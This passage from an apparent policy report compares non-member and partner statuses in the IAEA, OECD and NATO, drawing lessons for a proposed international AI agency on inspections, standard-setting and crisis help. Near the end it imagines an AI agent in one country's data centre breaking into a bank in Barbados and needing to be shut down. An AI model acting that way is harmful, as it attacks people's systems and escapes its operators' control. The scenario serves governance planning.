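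Membership in a regional group does not guarantee a country a seat on the Board. The Bahamian delegate pointed out that Caribbean countries made up more than a third of the Latin American and Caribbean Group, but none had ever served on the Board. Barbados could face the same problem in an AI agency even if it joined as a full member and paid its dues.

The campaign has had some success. Bahrain, Brunei and Nepal joined groups in 2024. Cambodia has since joined one, and Kazakhstan did so in November 2025, after 31 years as an IAEA member. That leaves 12 states without a group, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan’s Efforts*.

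A permanent solution looks distant. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board and assign every member to a region. Two-thirds of the members have to ratify it, which now means well over 100 states, and by September 2024 fewer than 70 had done so. The number required keeps rising as the IAEA admits new members. The amendment also cannot take effect until the Board and the Conference have agreed on a list that places every member in a region, and the regional groups have failed to agree on one. Argentina's delegate added that states outside the groups have little reason to ratify while they remain excluded.

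IAEA members now find it harder to agree on other matters too. Russia's mission in Vienna told RIA Novosti that the September 2026 Conference adopted none of its five traditional resolutions, which guide the agency's work on safeguards, safety and technical cooperation.

An AI agency could avoid this problem by assigning each state to a region on the day it joins, so that a new member would not need the approval of neighbours who compete for the same seats.

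### The benefits of membership

Membership matters more for assistance than for inspection. Under the Statute, any member or group of members can ask for materials, equipment or services for a peaceful nuclear project. The Board then decides, considering the special needs of poorer regions. The agency also encourages members to exchange information and can arrange for one member to supply nuclear material to another.

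A member that wants assistance with a project must promise that the project will serve no military purpose, and must accept safeguards on it. So even a member outside the NPT must let inspectors in to get this help.

In practice, non-members can receive some assistance. Palestine already takes part in technical cooperation, and the 2025 resolution called for more. But a member has a right to apply for assistance, while Palestine relies on other states to sponsor and pass resolutions on its behalf. Its supporters have had enough votes so far. A small state without the support of a large bloc would have less reason to expect the same treatment.

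An AI agency could easily adapt the link between assistance and safeguards. If it lent computing power to Barbados, it could require access to the machines it had supplied without asking to inspect anything else in the country.

### What an AI agency could copy

The IAEA's most useful lesson for an AI agency is to keep inspection separate from membership. Malaysia could sign an agreement that opened the data centres in Johor to inspectors without joining the agency. If it joined and later left, the agreement could remain in force. The founding treaty would need a clause like the one in the IAEA Statute, which lets the agency inspect any state that requests it.

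Agreements that cover only listed facilities are also worth copying, at least as a beginning. Nuclear suppliers made inspection a condition of sale, and the governments that control exports of advanced chips could do the same for the data centres that receive them. This would work without a universal treaty, but, as with Israel's agreement, inspectors would learn nothing about activity at sites that are not on the list. A developer could avoid inspection by moving a training run to an unlisted data centre, which is much easier than moving a reactor.

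Nearly every state has joined the NPT, so the IAEA can cite an existing duty when it asks a non-member for a comprehensive agreement. No treaty obliges a state to admit inspectors to its data centres or AI laboratories. Until one does, an AI agency would have to negotiate with each non-member separately, and most of the resulting agreements would probably be limited, like Israel's, rather than comprehensive, like Palestine's. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the 2025 proposal for an International AI Agency, pairs the agency with a counterpart to the NPT, as its title indicates.

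However, it would be a mistake to copy the NPT too closely, because its strictest duties fall on states that have given up nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers choose which facilities to open to inspection. An AI treaty modelled on it would allow full inspection in Barbados, which has almost nothing to inspect, and let the United States and China decide which laboratories inspectors could enter. The states with frontier capability would need to accept the heaviest inspection, but they are also best able to refuse it.

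Verification would also differ. IAEA inspectors can compare a state's accounts with the uranium and plutonium they find, because the material is physical and hard to make. An AI agency could count chips in a similar way, but the same chips also do ordinary commercial work, so inspectors could not tell from a count what the chips had been used to train. A finished model can also be copied to another country without moving any chips.

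## OECD partners: joining the work committee by committee

The IAEA keeps inspection separate from membership. The OECD makes finer divisions, letting non-member states join individual committees on different terms in each. For example, India has a standing invitation to the Competition Committee's open meetings, but the Trade Committee invites it to one meeting at a time.

The OECD has 38 members and does most of its work in committees of national officials, who compare policies, draft standards and examine one another's laws in "peer reviews". Most of the standards are recommendations without legal force, and the OECD has no inspectors. Its experience is therefore a good guide to how an AI agency could write standards, but of little use for planning inspections of data centres.

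### Invitees, Participants and Associates

The *Revised Resolution of the Council on Partnerships in OECD Bodies* (OECD, 2022) creates three categories for non-members. (The Council is the OECD's governing body, where every member has a seat.) An Invitee comes to one meeting at a time, a Participant may attend all of a committee's open meetings, and an Associate takes part in nearly everything, including decisions. The table shows the fees the OECD charged for most committees in 2024.

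| | Invitee | Participant | Associate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends | Single meetings or agenda items, none of them confidential | All non-confidential meetings | All meetings, with a few exceptions |
| Speaks | If the chair allows it | Yes, and may propose agenda items | As members do |
| Takes part in decisions | No | No | Yes |
| Can sit on the bureau, the committee's steering group | No | No | Yes |
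| Must follow the committee's decisions | No | Only those it expressly accepts | Yes, unless it states otherwise |
| Must show | Nothing in advance | That it can and will contribute | Policies that meet the committee's standards, and adherence to its main legal instruments |
| Annual fee | None | €13,800 | €26,000 or €65,800, as the committee chooses |
| Notice before the status ends | None | 12 months | 12 months |

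An OECD Associate has far more rights than a WHO associate, which cannot vote in that body's main committees. But an OECD Associate cannot take part in discussions about admitting new OECD members, or about other states' adherence to instruments it has not accepted itself. The resolution does not apply to the Council, so an Associate can help draft a recommendation, but only the full members decide whether the OECD adopts it.

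Members control which states can join a committee's work as partners. Each committee lists its partners in a "participation plan", which the Council must approve by mutual agreement, so in practice one determined member can hold it up. A state can also apply on its own initiative. The OECD's staff then notify the members, and the application fails if any of them objects within 15 days. The resolution does not require the objecting member to give a reason. In an AI agency, the same rule would let any member keep a rival out of a committee.

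One provision discourages committees from keeping states as Invitees, the lowest status, indefinitely. Committees must review their plans at least every two years. If a committee has regularly invited a state as an Invitee for four years or more and still does not propose it as a Participant, it must explain why on the record, though it does not have to promote the state.

The notice period gives partners limited protection. A committee can suspend a Participant or Associate that repeatedly fails to meet its obligations, such as paying its fee, and the Council can then end the status. The Council can also act for political reasons. On 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, it suspended Russia and Belarus from OECD bodies with immediate effect.

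### Brazil's route through the Competition Committee

The Competition Committee, which deals with cartels, mergers and monopolies, has partners in all three categories. The OECD lists them in its *Participation Plan* for the committee, in a version that dates from June 2022 or later. China has been an Invitee since 2013, and Barbados and Malaysia since 2014. As Invitees, they pay no fee and have no obligations, but they cannot put a subject on the agenda.

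Taiwan has a higher status than China in this committee. It has been a Participant since 2001 under the name "Chinese Taipei", so it pays a fee, proposes agenda items and attends every open meeting. The OECD can admit Taiwan because it invites "economies" as well as countries, and because China, as a non-member, cannot object. An AI agency with China as a full member could also invite "economies", but China would have 15 days to block Taiwan's application.

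Brazil has risen furthest. It started in the late 1990s as an observer, the forerunner of a Participant, so it seems never to have been an Invitee in this committee. Sousa and Colin (2020), in *O processo de acessão ao Comitê de Concorrência da OCDE*, describe how it moved up. For two decades Brazil sent papers to the committee and had no part in its decisions, yet it changed its own law along OECD lines. Peer reviews in 2005 and 2010 helped shape its 2011 competition law, including the rule that companies must notify the authorities before they merge.

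In December 2017 Brazil asked to become an Associate. The committee's chair welcomed the request but wanted a third peer review first, at Brazil's expense. The review cost €133,113, about twice the annual fee an Associate in this committee paid in 2024. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, had a month to answer the OECD's questionnaire, and its answers ran to 161 pages. OECD reviewers visited Brazil in July 2018 to interview officials and lawyers. In November, delegates from Denmark, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa (itself only a Participant) questioned the Brazilians in Paris. CADE had held rehearsals and hired a public-speaking consultant to prepare for the session.

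The Council approved the request in February 2019, 14 months after Brazil made it. As an Associate, Brazil gained a vote, priority in speaking and entry to closed meetings. From June 2019 it was also on the team drafting a recommendation on competitive neutrality, the principle that governments should not favour state-owned companies over private ones. That recommendation is now one of eight that any new Associate of the committee must accept. In November 2022 the committee elected CADE's president to its bureau, the first Brazilian to sit there, according to CADE.

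Brazil's experience shows that a state without OECD membership can come to shape a committee's rules. But Brazil is a large economy with a well-staffed competition authority and had more than 20 years of practice. The committee's plan lists only one other Associate, Romania, an EU country that was also applying for OECD membership. Barbados could hardly justify the cost of the review, let alone the annual fee.

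### The five Key Partners

In May 2007 the OECD invited Chile, Estonia, Israel, Russia and Slovenia to open membership talks. The same day, it offered Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa "enhanced engagement, with a view to possible membership", as Investment Executive reported. The Council would decide whether to open talks with these five in light of their willingness and ability to adopt OECD standards. The OECD later named them Key Partners.

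A committee may invite a Key Partner as an Invitee or a Participant without the Council's approval, but it needs that approval to make one an Associate. The Council expects every committee to give these countries priority. The status carries no other rights. A Key Partner has no seat in the Council and no guarantee of membership talks.

By November 2026, two of the five partners had opened talks on joining the OECD, but neither had joined. Brazil opened talks in January 2022, nearly 15 years after the offer, and Indonesia in February 2024, after nearly 17. The table compares the five, using figures from two OECD reports, *The OECD's Global Relations* (2018) and *The Secretary-General's Report to Ministers on Global Relations* (2021). The partnerships include places in related bodies, such as the Global Partnership on AI.

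| Key Partner | Partnerships as Participant, Associate or equivalent, 2021 | Legal instruments accepted, 2018 | Legal instruments accepted, 2021 | Membership talks by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 37 | 38 | 99 | Open since 2022 |
| South Africa | 26 | 19 | 23 | Not opened |
| India | 16 | 12 | 14 | Not opened |
| China | 11 | 7 | 9 | Not opened |
| Indonesia | 10 | 11 | 15 | Open since 2024 |

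Taking part in more committees does not seem to have led to membership talks. Indonesia had the fewest partnerships of the five in 2021 but opened talks three years later, while South Africa had more than twice as many and did not. The governments of Brazil and Indonesia both wanted to join. Brazil applied in 2017 and waited more than four years for the Council's decision. Not all of the time since 2007 was therefore spent waiting for membership.

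Some Key Partners have not accepted some of the places they were offered. In 2018 the five had yet to take up 42 invitations to become a Participant or an Associate. They can be selective about which work they join. All five joined the OECD's tax project, but when the OECD invited them all to join the discussions on revising its principles of corporate governance as Associates, only Brazil and China formally accepted.

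The prospect of membership appears to change policy more than partner status does. Brazil accepted another 61 legal instruments in the three years after 2018, while trying to show it was ready to join. The other four partners accepted 12 between them. The difference is large, although accepting a recommendation is not the same as carrying it out, and Brazil started with those that needed little change to its laws.

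Four of the five countries that the OECD invited directly to membership talks in 2007 (Chile, Estonia, Israel and Slovenia) were members by the end of 2010. The OECD suspended talks with the fifth, Russia, in March 2014, days before Russia annexed Crimea. Latvia, Lithuania, Colombia and Costa Rica have joined since, and none of them was ever a Key Partner. The Key Partners were offered "possible membership", but none has joined so far. Smaller economies may simply be easier to absorb.

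Indonesia may be the first of the partners to become a member, which will require the agreement of every existing member. As a candidate, it may attend all the substantive committees, but it has no part in their decisions unless it is already an Associate there. It submitted an assessment of its own laws in June 2025, and 25 expert committees began to review them. On 25 November 2026 its chief economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, gave the government's estimate that it had completed about 80 percent of the process. It still has to revise its laws on corruption, competition and statistics, according to Okezone's *Demi Gabung OECD, RI Revisi 3 Undang-Undang Sekaligus* (2026). Jakarta Globe's *Indonesia Submits Key OECD Document, Inches Closer to Full Membership* reported in 2025 that Indonesia hoped to join by 2027. It now aims for 2028, according to JawaPos's *Prabowo Terima Sekjen OECD,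 Targetkan Indonesia Jadi Anggota Pertama dari ASEAN*.

Brazil also remains a candidate. China, India and South Africa are not among the eight accession countries the OECD listed for a parliamentary meeting in 2025. In September 2026 the OECD still described all five as Key Partners on its *Members and partners* page.

### "Equal footing" in the tax negotiations

Associates are rare in most OECD committees. Tax is the main exception, and it is the best test of whether non-members with the same rights as members also have the same influence.

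Multinational companies can cut their tax bills by reporting profits in places where they do little business but pay low rates. Tax officials call this base erosion and profit shifting, or BEPS. In 2015 the OECD and the G20 group of large economies agreed on 15 measures against it. These would work badly if companies could shift their profits to countries that did not apply them, so in 2016 the OECD opened the project to any country or territory willing to adopt the main rules. An AI agency's inspections would have the same weakness if Malaysia stayed outside the agency and developers could rent computing power in Johor.

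The new body, called the Inclusive Framework, had 113 members by 2018 and now has nearly 150, about four times as many as the OECD itself. Members outside the OECD take part as Associates. Most paid €23,800 in 2024. They also commit to four minimum standards, and the other members review whether they comply. The OECD describes Associates as participating "on an equal footing", but OECD and G20 governments had settled the four standards before most Associates joined, so most had to apply rules that others had written.

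A steering group of about two dozen members guides the Inclusive Framework's work, groups of national tax officials negotiate the details, and the OECD's staff prepare the drafts. The Framework decides by consensus without voting, and a government that raises no objection counts as agreeing. Barbados therefore has the same formal power to object as Germany, but an objection is only useful if someone in the finance ministry has read the draft and worked out what it would cost before the deadline. A ministry with a handful of international tax specialists cannot follow several technical groups at once.

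In 2021 the framework negotiated its most ambitious agreement, which has two "pillars". Pillar One would let countries tax a share of the profits of the very largest companies that have customers there, even if the companies have no office there. Pillar Two sets a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinationals. If a company pays less than that in one country, another country can collect the difference.

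The main numbers came from a much smaller group, the G7. In early June 2021 its finance ministers backed a minimum tax rate of at least 15 percent and proposed letting customers' countries tax at least 20 percent of the largest companies' profits above a 10 percent margin. The African Tax Administration Forum, which represents African revenue authorities, wanted a minimum rate of 20 percent and a 35 percent share of those profits. The final agreement in October set the minimum rate at 15 percent and the share at 25 percent.

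Developing countries won some concessions that made the agreement more acceptable to small states but didn't change its basic design. Under Pillar One, a country can normally tax a share of a company's profits only if the company earns at least €1 million there, but for small economies the threshold is €250,000. Some developing countries with few tax disputes could also choose whether to accept binding dispute settlement.

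### The four countries that declined

In July 2021, 130 of the framework's 139 members supported an outline of the deal. Barbados was one of the nine that did not, but it added its support in August. By October, all of the 140 members had agreed except Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka.

Nigeria and Kenya gave the clearest reasons. Pillar One covers only companies with worldwide sales above €20 billion, and Nigerian officials objected that few of the multinationals operating in their country were that large. They also did not want an outside panel to make binding decisions in Nigerian tax disputes. Kenya had introduced a tax on digital services in January 2021 and would have had to give it up. Both governments would have given up an existing power in exchange for revenue they might not receive.

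The refusals show that Associates can reject a project's outcome and keep their places in the framework. The OECD resolution expects Associates in a project to support its outcome unless they state otherwise, as these four did. But their refusals did not stop the agreement and only partly protected them from its effects. If a multinational pays too little tax in Nigeria, the country where its parent company is based can collect the difference under Pillar Two, whether or not Nigeria agreed to the rules.

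The United States later resisted the same agreement more successfully. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States, and Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on countries that applied it to American companies. In June the G7 agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the two main rules for collecting the minimum tax abroad, and the Inclusive Framework adopted an arrangement along these lines in January 2026. Nigeria had the same formal right to object as the United States, but only the United States could make it expensive for other countries to ignore its objection.

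Research on the negotiations supports a similar but less bleak view. *At the Table, Off the Menu?* (Christensen, Hearson and Randriamanalina, 2020) draws on interviews with negotiators and other officials. It found that lower-income countries faced serious practical obstacles and that most had little influence, though some had won modest changes, helped by growing expertise and by working together. The study appeared before the 2021 agreement, so it does not explain the final terms, but the threshold for small economies is similar to the modest gains it describes.

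The OECD defends its record by pointing out that countries outside the OECD sit on the steering group and that the framework has had a Jamaican co-chair alongside a French one. It also cites Tax Inspectors Without Borders, which it runs with the UN Development Programme to send experienced auditors to help developing countries. It argues that, relative to the corporate tax they already collect, developing countries stand to gain more from Pillar One than rich ones. In 2018 it reported that 78 countries and territories, including four of the five Key Partners, had signed a treaty to carry out some of the BEPS measures.

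Some of this is persuasive. A poor country probably collects more tax with the OECD's help than without it, and before 2016 it would not have attended the meetings. But attendance and signatures do not measure influence. A government may sign because it likes the rules, or because it expects companies and larger countries to follow them even if it doesn't sign. The revenue argument has also weakened, since Pillar One needs a treaty that has not come into force.

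### A rival negotiation at the UN

African governments responded by trying to move the subject to the UN, where every state has a vote. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General reported that the OECD's tax rules often did not meet developing countries' needs. On 22 November that year, a committee of the General Assembly voted by 125 to 48, with 9 abstentions, to begin work on a UN tax convention. Nigeria had introduced the resolution for the African states. All five Key Partners voted for it, while the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU's members voted against. Nearly all the large countries on both sides already belonged to the Inclusive Framework, but several years as Associates had not convinced the Key Partners that the OECD should remain the only place to negotiate.

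The Assembly approved terms of reference in December 2024 by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. They provide for a framework convention and two early protocols, one on taxing cross-border services in a digital economy and the other on tax disputes. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. The remaining states have been negotiating the texts since August 2025 and are due to submit them to the Assembly in 2027.

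At the UN, unlike in the Inclusive Framework, a majority can adopt a text over the objections of rich countries, but it cannot make them ratify it. A convention without the United States would have limited effect on American multinationals, just as an AI treaty written by states without frontier developers would not give inspectors access to American laboratories. Developing countries have more control over the draft in the UN talks than they had at the OECD, but the main economies are less likely to apply the resulting rules.

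### Fitting the status to the state

The OECD's system would suit an AI agency whose members differ as much as Barbados and Malaysia do. Barbados could be a Participant in a committee on incidents, where it needs early warning, and an Invitee elsewhere, so its few specialists would not have to follow everything. Malaysia could be an Associate in the committee that sets rules for data centres, with a vote on those rules in return for accepting them. The OECD already handles AI this way, as its *Participation Plan* for digital policy also covers its Working Party on AI Governance.

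Entry conditions could also deal with part of the American problem. The Competition Committee gives a vote only to non-members that accept its main recommendations and pass a review. If an AI agency did the same, the United States could not vote on inspection rules as an Associate while refusing inspection itself. But this would work only if members were willing to go without the United States as an Associate, and the exemption for American companies suggests they might not be.

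The tax negotiations also show that a vote gives partners limited influence if it comes after the main terms are set. Most Associates in the Inclusive Framework received texts whose main terms the G7 had already settled, whereas Brazil gained real influence over competition policy when it joined a drafting team. An AI agency that wanted its associates to have a role like Brazil's would need to reserve places for them in the groups that write the first drafts, and pay for the specialists to fill those places. It could also let associates reopen older rules when they join, although the founding members would probably resist that more than giving them a vote.

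## NATO partners: cooperation without the defence guarantee

An OECD Associate can have almost everything that a member has in a committee, because members give up little by sharing that work. NATO's main benefit is its members' promise to treat an attack on one of them as an attack on all, which is much harder to share because keeping it could mean going to war. NATO trains with its partners and takes their troops on its missions, but it has never extended the promise to them. An AI agency would similarly have to decide whether to offer partners the benefit its members were least willing to share.

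### The Partnership for Peace

After the Cold War, many of NATO's former opponents in Eastern Europe wanted to join it. In January 1994 NATO offered them and other European states a Partnership for Peace instead. States joined by signing a short Framework Document, in which they promised to respect existing borders, settle disputes peacefully, keep their armed forces under democratic control and be open about their defence budgets.

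Each partner then decided how closely to cooperate. It told NATO which political steps it would take and which troops or facilities it could offer, and NATO proposed joint exercises and other activities. The two sides used these to draw up an individual programme. The early exercises prepared troops for peacekeeping, search and rescue, and humanitarian work. Partners that took part received some of the technical data their forces needed to operate alongside NATO's. They paid their own costs, although NATO now helps some countries attend particular events.

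Partners still choose their own priorities, now in a four-year programme. They can choose from about 1,400 activities, according to NATO's *Partnership for Peace programme* (2024). Partners that send troops on a mission can help shape decisions about it, but NATO says they do not have the same decision-making authority as members.

The most important clause for a partner in danger is paragraph 8 of the Framework Document, in which NATO promises to consult any active partner that "perceives a direct threat to its territorial integrity, political independence, or security". Members have a similar duty under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty to consult one another whenever any of them believes that a member is under threat.

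The Framework Document entitles partners to consultation, but it has no equivalent of Article 5 of the treaty, the defence guarantee. Under Article 5, if one member is attacked in Europe or North America, every other member must assist it. Each decides for itself what action is necessary, which may include armed force, so even members are not promised a particular number of troops.

### Partnerships in the Mediterranean and the Gulf

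NATO has two regional programmes for countries further south. The Mediterranean Dialogue began in 1994 and now includes Algeria, Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Mauritania, Morocco and Tunisia. The Istanbul Cooperation Initiative began in 2004 and includes Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to NATO, Oman and Saudi Arabia take part in some of the initiative's activities but have not joined.

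| | Full members | Partnership for Peace | Mediterranean Dialogue | Istanbul Cooperation Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 32 | 18 | 7 | 4 |
| Talks when under threat | Yes | Yes, for active partners that see a direct threat | Political talks, but no specific promise | Political talks, but no specific promise |
| Defence guarantee | Yes | No | No | No |
| Route to membership | Already members | Open to European states, if every member agrees | No, because the treaty admits only European states | No, for the same reason |

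The programmes differ less in training than they used to. In 2011 NATO opened the Partnership for Peace's exercises and activities, in principle, to all its partners, including countries such as Japan and Australia that belong to none of the three programmes. The programmes now differ mainly in whether they promise talks with NATO and offer a chance of joining it.

The Istanbul initiative also has the most explicit limits. In its founding text, NATO states that the initiative is not meant to lead to membership or provide security guarantees. A Gulf government could therefore plan its defence knowing that the initiative did not promise NATO protection.

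### Sixteen partners that became members

Of the 34 states that have signed the Partnership for Peace Framework Document, 16 had joined NATO by March 2024. The table uses the dates in NATO's *Signatures of Partnership for Peace Framework Document* (2024).

| Joined NATO | Former partners | Years since signing, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Czechia, Hungary, Poland | 5 |
| 2004 | Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | 10 |
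| 2009 | Albania, Croatia | 15 and 9 |
| 2017 | Montenegro | 10 |
| 2020 | North Macedonia | 24 |
| 2023 | Finland | 29 |
| 2024 | Sweden | 30 |

The median wait was about ten years. This is a far better record than that of the OECD's five Key Partners, none of which has become a member in almost two decades. The record looks even better without the states that never wanted to join. Of the 18 remaining signatories, only Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine have sought membership for years without getting it. The others include neutral countries such as Switzerland and Austria, five Central Asian states, and Russia and Belarus, whose partnerships NATO has suspended, according to EGIC (2024), a think tank on European and Gulf affairs.

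These figures do not show that partnership caused the accessions. Poland would have pressed to join NATO with or without it. NATO's 1994 invitation said that active partners would have a role in its expansion, but it did not promise any of them membership. The Congressional Research Service's *Partnership For Peace* (1994) told American legislators that relations with Russia would probably decide which partners became members. A single member can also delay an accession, because the treaty requires unanimity. North Macedonia waited so long mainly because Greece objected to its name.

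### Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden signed the Framework Document on the same day in May 1994 and stayed partners for almost three decades because both preferred to remain outside military alliances. They sent troops to NATO's missions in Kosovo and Afghanistan, and in 2014 they were among the first partners to which NATO gave "enhanced opportunities", such as regular talks on security and easier access to exercises.

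Finland and Sweden changed their minds about joining NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and they applied together that May. They already had about the closest partnership NATO offered, but they could see that Ukraine, which had the same enhanced status, was fighting without NATO troops. Their decision is probably the best evidence of what partnership was worth as protection, because both governments had been partners themselves and decided it was not enough.

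The period between applying and joining was dangerous for Finland and Sweden, because Russia knew they were about to gain a defence guarantee they did not yet have. A week before they applied, Britain signed declarations with each of them, promising help if they were attacked. Finland became a member in less than 11 months, but Sweden took almost 22 because Turkey and Hungary delayed approving its membership. Both countries' armies had long practised with NATO forces, so they had little to change before joining.

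### Georgia and Ukraine

Georgia and Ukraine wanted to join much earlier. At NATO's summit in Bucharest in April 2008, the United States proposed giving them a Membership Action Plan, the programme that prepares candidates. Germany, France and other members opposed it. The summit's declaration stated that the two countries "will become members of NATO" but offered no action plan or date.

The Moscow Times reported at the time that a NATO official called this a perfect compromise in which "everyone goes home happy". NATO's secretary general denied that the sentence was ambiguous. Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, later called it a compromise that satisfied no one, according to UNIAN's *The German Chancellor Identified NATO's Main Mistake Regarding Ukraine*. He said candidates needed the action plan to make progress, and without it they had only a promise.

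Four months after the summit, Russian troops invaded Georgia. An inquiry for the EU found that open fighting began when Georgia shelled the capital of South Ossetia, a breakaway region, and that Russia's response went far beyond self-defence. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. As paragraph 8 suggests it would, NATO held talks with both partners and condemned Russia, but it sent no troops to fight for either.

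Ukraine has nevertheless received large amounts of aid. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said on 2 December 2026 that aid for the year had reached about €67 billion of the €70 billion members had pledged, according to UNN's *Security Guarantees for Ukraine*. Members give this money voluntarily and have to agree on it again each year.

NATO has still not set a date for the membership it promised Ukraine in 2008. Rutte calls Ukraine's path to membership irreversible but admits that the 32 members do not agree on it. Western governments are instead discussing a guarantee "like Article 5" to follow a ceasefire. President Volodymyr Zelensky has asked who would defend Ukraine under such a guarantee, how, and whether it would outlast Donald Trump's presidency, as Calea Europeană's *Zelenski, despre aderarea Ucrainei la NATO* (2026) reports. He wants the answers in writing. Russia's deputy foreign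 minister, Sergei Ryabkov, has rejected even "partial membership", according to 24hod.sk's *Francúzsko chce otvoriť otázku vstupu Ukrajiny do NATO* (2026).

### Did the promise make war more likely?

There are two main arguments that a half-commitment is dangerous, and the first concerns how the opponent reacts. Benson and Smith (2022), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, argue that a defensive alliance deters attack once it exists, but that the expectation of a new one can provoke an attack. Because an alliance takes time to form and sharply shifts the balance of power, a hostile state that sees one coming may prefer to fight while its target is still alone. They find this mechanism in several historical cases, including some of NATO's expansions.

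The other argument concerns the partner. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, describes American support for Ukraine as moral hazard, in which a party takes more risk because it expects someone else to protect it. In its view, the promises that began at Bucharest gave Kyiv false hope and led it to make bad decisions.

People who accept that the "grey zone" is dangerous draw opposite conclusions from it. Damon Wilson and David Kramer of the Atlantic Council argued in 2018 that NATO should end it by admitting Georgia and Ukraine. The Cato Institute quotes their report as an example of reckless thinking and wants NATO to stop expanding. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in November 2026 that the war could probably have been avoided if Ukraine had joined after the American proposal of 2008, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky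 calls for NATO to admit Ukraine at alliance assembly*. Former chancellor Angela Merkel has defended her refusal of that proposal, pointing out that many Ukrainians did not want membership at the time.

Merz leaves out how long membership would have taken. The United States had proposed an action plan, not immediate membership, and Albania took ten years to go from an action plan to membership. Ukraine might have spent those years in the position that Benson and Smith consider most dangerous.

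Goldgeier and Taylor (2026) doubt that NATO was the main cause. They accept that its enlargement contributed to the decline in relations with Russia, but argue that it did so largely because Russian imperialists never fully accepted Eastern Europe's sovereignty and rejected Ukraine's altogether. If they are right, a clearer refusal in 2008 would not have kept Ukraine safe.

The timing partly supports each side. Georgia fits the theory of Benson and Smith fairly well, since the war came within months of the promise. Ukraine fits less well, because it had a law against joining military blocs when Russia took Crimea, and in early 2022 it was no closer to membership than in 2008. Russia might still have feared Ukraine's growing military ties with the West, which did not depend on membership. Russia did not attack Finland in the months between its application and accession, which seems to count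 against the theory, but much of Russia's army was busy in Ukraine at the time.

Comparing the two pairs of countries can't settle the question. Finland and Sweden were rich, stable and members of the EU, whose treaty also obliges members to help one another if attacked. Russia had no troops on their territory and had not treated them as part of its sphere of influence, as it had Georgia and Ukraine. Their safety therefore shouldn't be credited to the lack of a NATO promise. It is safer to conclude that the Bucharest sentence gave Georgia and Ukraine no protection and may have increased their danger.

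A formal commitment also seems to affect whether the public will support a war. *Defense treaties affect support of military action*, from the University of Georgia in the United States, describes a study that found Americans more willing to back military action, and to tolerate deaths in it, when reminded of their country's international commitments. A partner can't count on that effect.

### What the partners gained

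Defenders of partnership reply that it was never meant to replace the guarantee and that it had practical benefits. Partners learned to use the same procedures and communications as NATO forces. Some sent peacekeepers to Bosnia in 1996, two years after the programme began. This preparation helped Finland and Sweden when they needed to join quickly.

Ukraine's army also fought much better in 2022 than in 2014. Western training surely helped, though it is hard to say how much NATO's programmes contributed. American, British and Canadian missions trained tens of thousands of Ukrainian soldiers under their own agreements, and Ukrainians had gained eight years of combat experience in the east.

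NATO can reduce these benefits without formally ending a country's partner status. After Georgia's 2024 elections, NATO reviewed its engagement with the country and gave some of its support lower priority, according to OC Media's *NATO says it ‘reviewed engagement’ with Georgia following 2024 elections and aftermath*, although joint exercises continued. In July 2026 NATO invited Ukraine, Japan, Qatar and other partners to events at its summit in Ankara but left Georgia off the programme for the first time, Euronews reported. Georgia's ruling party denied that the country was isolated and said the summit had no meetings of the kind Georgia used to attend. A partner can also choose to withdraw. Malta suspended its participation in 1996, 18 months after signing, and returned in 2008.

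### What an AI agency could keep for its members

NATO is only a loose analogy for an AI agency, but the agency would also need to decide which benefit to reserve for members. The obvious candidates are access to advanced models, security cooperation and help after an attack that uses AI.

Model access is a poor choice because a developer's home government could cut off members and partners alike, as the US government's order to Anthropic showed. Security cooperation is a better choice. Members would want to withhold the most sensitive test results, but they could still give partners what they need to protect themselves, much as NATO shares the technical data needed for a joint exercise.

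Help after an attack is the closest counterpart to Article 5. Suppose an AI agent running in a member state's data centre breaks into a bank in Barbados, a partner state. Barbados would first need to know what the agent is and how it got in. Sharing that information would take almost no resources. Barbados might then need specialists to remove the agent from the bank's systems, but they are scarce, and in a large incident the members would want the same people. Finally, someone would have to stop the agent at its source, which might require the member's government to order a company to shut down a service that millions of customers use.

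The agency could give all partners a right to the warning and send them specialists when it has any to spare. Only full members would have a binding right to the other members' help, including the shutdown of a model. NATO offers a precedent for sending help without a duty to do so. *A more Ambitious and Expanded Framework for the Mediterranean Dialogue* (2004) lets Mediterranean partners ask NATO's disaster response centre for assistance but does not oblige NATO to provide it. Limiting guaranteed help to full members would give Malaysia a reason to accept the obligations of membership, including inspection of the data centres in Johor.

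In a crisis, Barbados could reasonably expect a prompt warning, an urgent meeting and an answer to its request for help. It might receive much more, as Ukraine has, but Ukraine's aid depended on powerful governments deciding that the war threatened them too. They might not decide the same about a crisis at a bank in Bridgetown. The agency should put these three minimum commitments in writing, with a deadline in hours for the warning, and state plainly what it does not promise, as NATO did in the Gulf. If it offers a partner eventual membership, it should attach conditions and a timetable.

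The analogy is weakest on what members risk by helping outsiders. NATO's members would risk a war with Russia by guaranteeing Ukraine's defence, whereas members of an AI agency would lose little by telling Barbados about an incident. They would often gain, because Barbados could report what it had seen of an agent that might attack their own banks next. Copying NATO's strict distinction between members and partners would make no sense for incident warnings. It makes more sense for specialist teams and for technical details that an attacker could use.

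AI also has no obvious equivalent of a neighbour that invades to prevent an accession, but Benson and Smith's logic could still apply in a milder form. A developer that expected Malaysia to admit inspectors next year would have a reason to finish a risky training run in Johor this year. The agency could reduce that danger by agreeing with Malaysia to start inspections on the day the country signed, before it became a full member.

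## Status tied to capability or payment: the Antarctic Treaty and CERN

Unlike NATO, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has a fixed test for full status: a state gains a say in governing the continent by doing research there. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, a country's rights depend partly on how much it pays. Both rules matter for an AI agency because most states without full status would lack frontier capability, and many would also be short of money.

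### A vote earned by research

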